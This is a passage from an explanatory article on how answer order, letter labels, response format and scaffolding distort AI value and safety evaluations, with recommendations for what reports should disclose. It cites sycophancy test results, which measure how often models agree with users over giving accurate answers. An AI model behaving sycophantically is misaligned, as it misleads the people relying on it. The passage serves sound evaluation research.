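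For the two Claude models, most of the change in the index came from switching software, since reasoning was off both times. Reasoning may explain less of the final drop in locked dilemmas than the table suggests, because Opus used it on only 127 of 720 answers even when allowed to reason at maximum effort. Adding an agent-style system prompt (standing instructions sent before the question) to the direct requests changed both Claude models' choices but didn't reproduce the results from the command-line program.

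Some dilemmas will appear locked by chance. If an undecided model answers at random, "A" has a 0.412 probability of being the more common letter in a set of 20 answers, "B" has the same probability, and otherwise the two tie. The probability that the same letter is more common in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, so a model that was undecided about all 18 dilemmas would appear locked on about six. Opus's original 11 and DeepSeek's 18 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's nine could be due to chance.

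Won and colleagues also report that across the nine models, the index falls as the share of locked dilemmas rises, with a correlation of −0.986. They acknowledge that this is largely arithmetic, because each locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index. The retests are better evidence that the low scores were unreliable, but they don't establish which setting shows a model's real values, and Won and colleagues don't claim that they do.

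It is less clear whether the problem persists in newer models. In a later batch with reasoning allowed, four Claude models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, appeared locked on three or four dilemmas each. An undecided model would appear locked on more than that by chance, so the counts alone don't establish a lock. With English versions of the dilemmas, Opus 5 was locked on at most one of the 18 at every level of reasoning effort, including the two at which it never reasoned.

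Clear disagreements between models are largely safe from position lock. If two models clearly favour opposite values in a dilemma after counterbalancing, neither can be fully locked, because a locked model would choose each value about 50 percent of the time. Such disagreements accounted for 73 to 88 percent of the measured distance between Grok-3 and several models from other developers. An evaluator can therefore trust the direction of a clear difference more than a finding that a model has no strong view.

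Even choices that are free of letter and position effects may not reflect one consistent set of values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare pairs of items in both orders, with random labels and four wordings. In one set, the model had to choose which person a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. These three choices form a cycle, which does not fit any single ranking. Across the tests, such cycles were too common to be random variation around one ranking, even with the wording and order held fixed.

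Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings, and that an average hides this. It also took more than one ranking to explain several models' comparisons of city populations, which have only one correct ranking. At least some of the rankings must therefore come from errors or shortcuts, so finding several in moral choices isn't enough to show that a model has several sets of values.

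### The same questions with and without options

Swapping the options tests the effect of their order, but not of having options at all. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions, once with options and once without them. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on the first three tests and of correct answers on the last two. BBQ is the English social-bias test on which KoBBQ is based.

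| Test | Questions | With options | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. Models looked safer without answer options on all three safety tests, but did better with them on MMLU. On the sycophancy test, which used questions from the model-written evaluations, removing the options also changed which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 led with options and rose from 57.1 to 60.0 percent without them, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1 to 75.0 percent. The stable rankings that Didenko and colleagues found across roles, topics and languages evidently don't extend to every change of format.

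The main caveat is that Gringras scored the two versions differently, using a program to extract the chosen letter from multiple-choice replies and a language model to judge open-ended ones. A lenient judge could raise the open-ended safety scores with no change in the model's behaviour. An automated audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no lenient judgements, but it was small and covered only one test, and Gringras says that blinded human scoring would be stronger. The lower MMLU scores show that the judging didn't raise every result, but they don't rule out leniency on the safety tests, because the judge's instructions differed from test to test.

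Some of the drop on MMLU came from questions that made no sense without their options. When Gringras excluded three questions that referred to the missing options, the advantage of multiple choice fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct-answer condition.

The differences don't measure option bias alone either, because removing the list of options also removes any clues in their wording, such as those in TruthfulQA. On a sycophancy question, it also removes a ready-made answer that agrees with the user. Giving the same models the multiple-choice questions with the options in every order would show how much of the 19.6 points comes from position or letter bias. The rest would come from other effects of the format and from the scoring.

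A deployed system can change the format without the evaluator noticing. Gringras also tested six models inside a system that splits each request into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the results. The share of safe answers across four tests fell from 75.9 percent with direct questions to 68.6 percent in this system. One likely reason is that splitting the requests removed most of the answer options. Of 150 requests examined more closely, half contained options, but only eight of the 423 calls that handled the parts did.

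Putting the options back into those calls recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four of the five models Gringras tested this way, and none of it for Llama 4. Part of the apparent drop in safety therefore seems to come from asking multiple-choice questions without their options. The rest could still reflect worse behaviour, and users of such a system would experience it whatever the cause.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

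Readers can't work out any of this from a single percentage. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* made a similar point about MMLU, where small changes such as writing "(1)" instead of "(A)" could change accuracy by about 5 percent and developers did not all run the test the same way. A shift of that size can decide whether a model passes a safety test.

For a two-option test, a few more figures are enough to show how much the result depends on position. For the model in the first example, they would be:

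| Figure | Value | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad choices with the bad option at A, and at B | 24% and 4% | How far the result depends on the arrangement |
| Bad choices over both orders | 14% | The average rate when the order is random |
| Items that position decides | 20% | How much of the test doesn't reveal a preference |
| Bad choices on the other items | 5% | What the model chose when content decided |
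| Possible range if content decided every item | 4% to 24% | Whether the verdict depends on unknown preferences |

With a limit of 10 percent, the evaluator can't yet tell from the last row whether the model is safe or unsafe on the basis of its preferences. If the limit applies to how often the model chooses the bad option when the order is random, the model clearly fails. The evaluator should report which of these two rates the limit refers to.

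Won and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for value tests. Evaluators should ask every question in both orders, record whether the most common letter stays the same, and publish the share of locked questions next to any index of how decided the model is. They should not interpret a low index until they have ruled out position lock, and should compare the number of locked questions with the number expected by chance. They can also report the index for the questions that are not locked, but not instead of the overall result.

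If the budget for prompts is limited, varying the order seems better than repeating one prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. Three repeats in balanced orders gave 62.5 percent agreement, and six repeats in one order gave 60.9 percent at the same cost. The difference is small, but only balanced orders can also reveal a position bias.

Reports should state how the bad answers were distributed across the letters or, for yes/no items, across the two words. They should give the full prompt, the labels and the language, and say whether the answer came from first-token probabilities or written text. They should also give the software, system prompt and reasoning setting along with the model's name, because the same model can behave differently when these change. For example, Opus 4.8 refused to pick a letter in 74 of 720 direct requests but never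 refused through the command-line program.

Evaluations should count refusals and unreadable replies separately and state the rule used to score them. Won and colleagues found that their software had at first searched whole replies for an "A" or a "B". On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its answers, writing, for example, "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", but the software recorded a letter anyway. This made the model look locked on a question it had mostly refused to answer.

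Finally, evaluators should fix the threshold, the set of option orders and the scoring rules before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who tried several arrangements of the Korean test could report one of the two that passed. If the verdict changes between reasonable arrangements, the report should give the range and call the result undecided. Han did something similar, describing the 93 percent criterion as sensitive to format instead of met.
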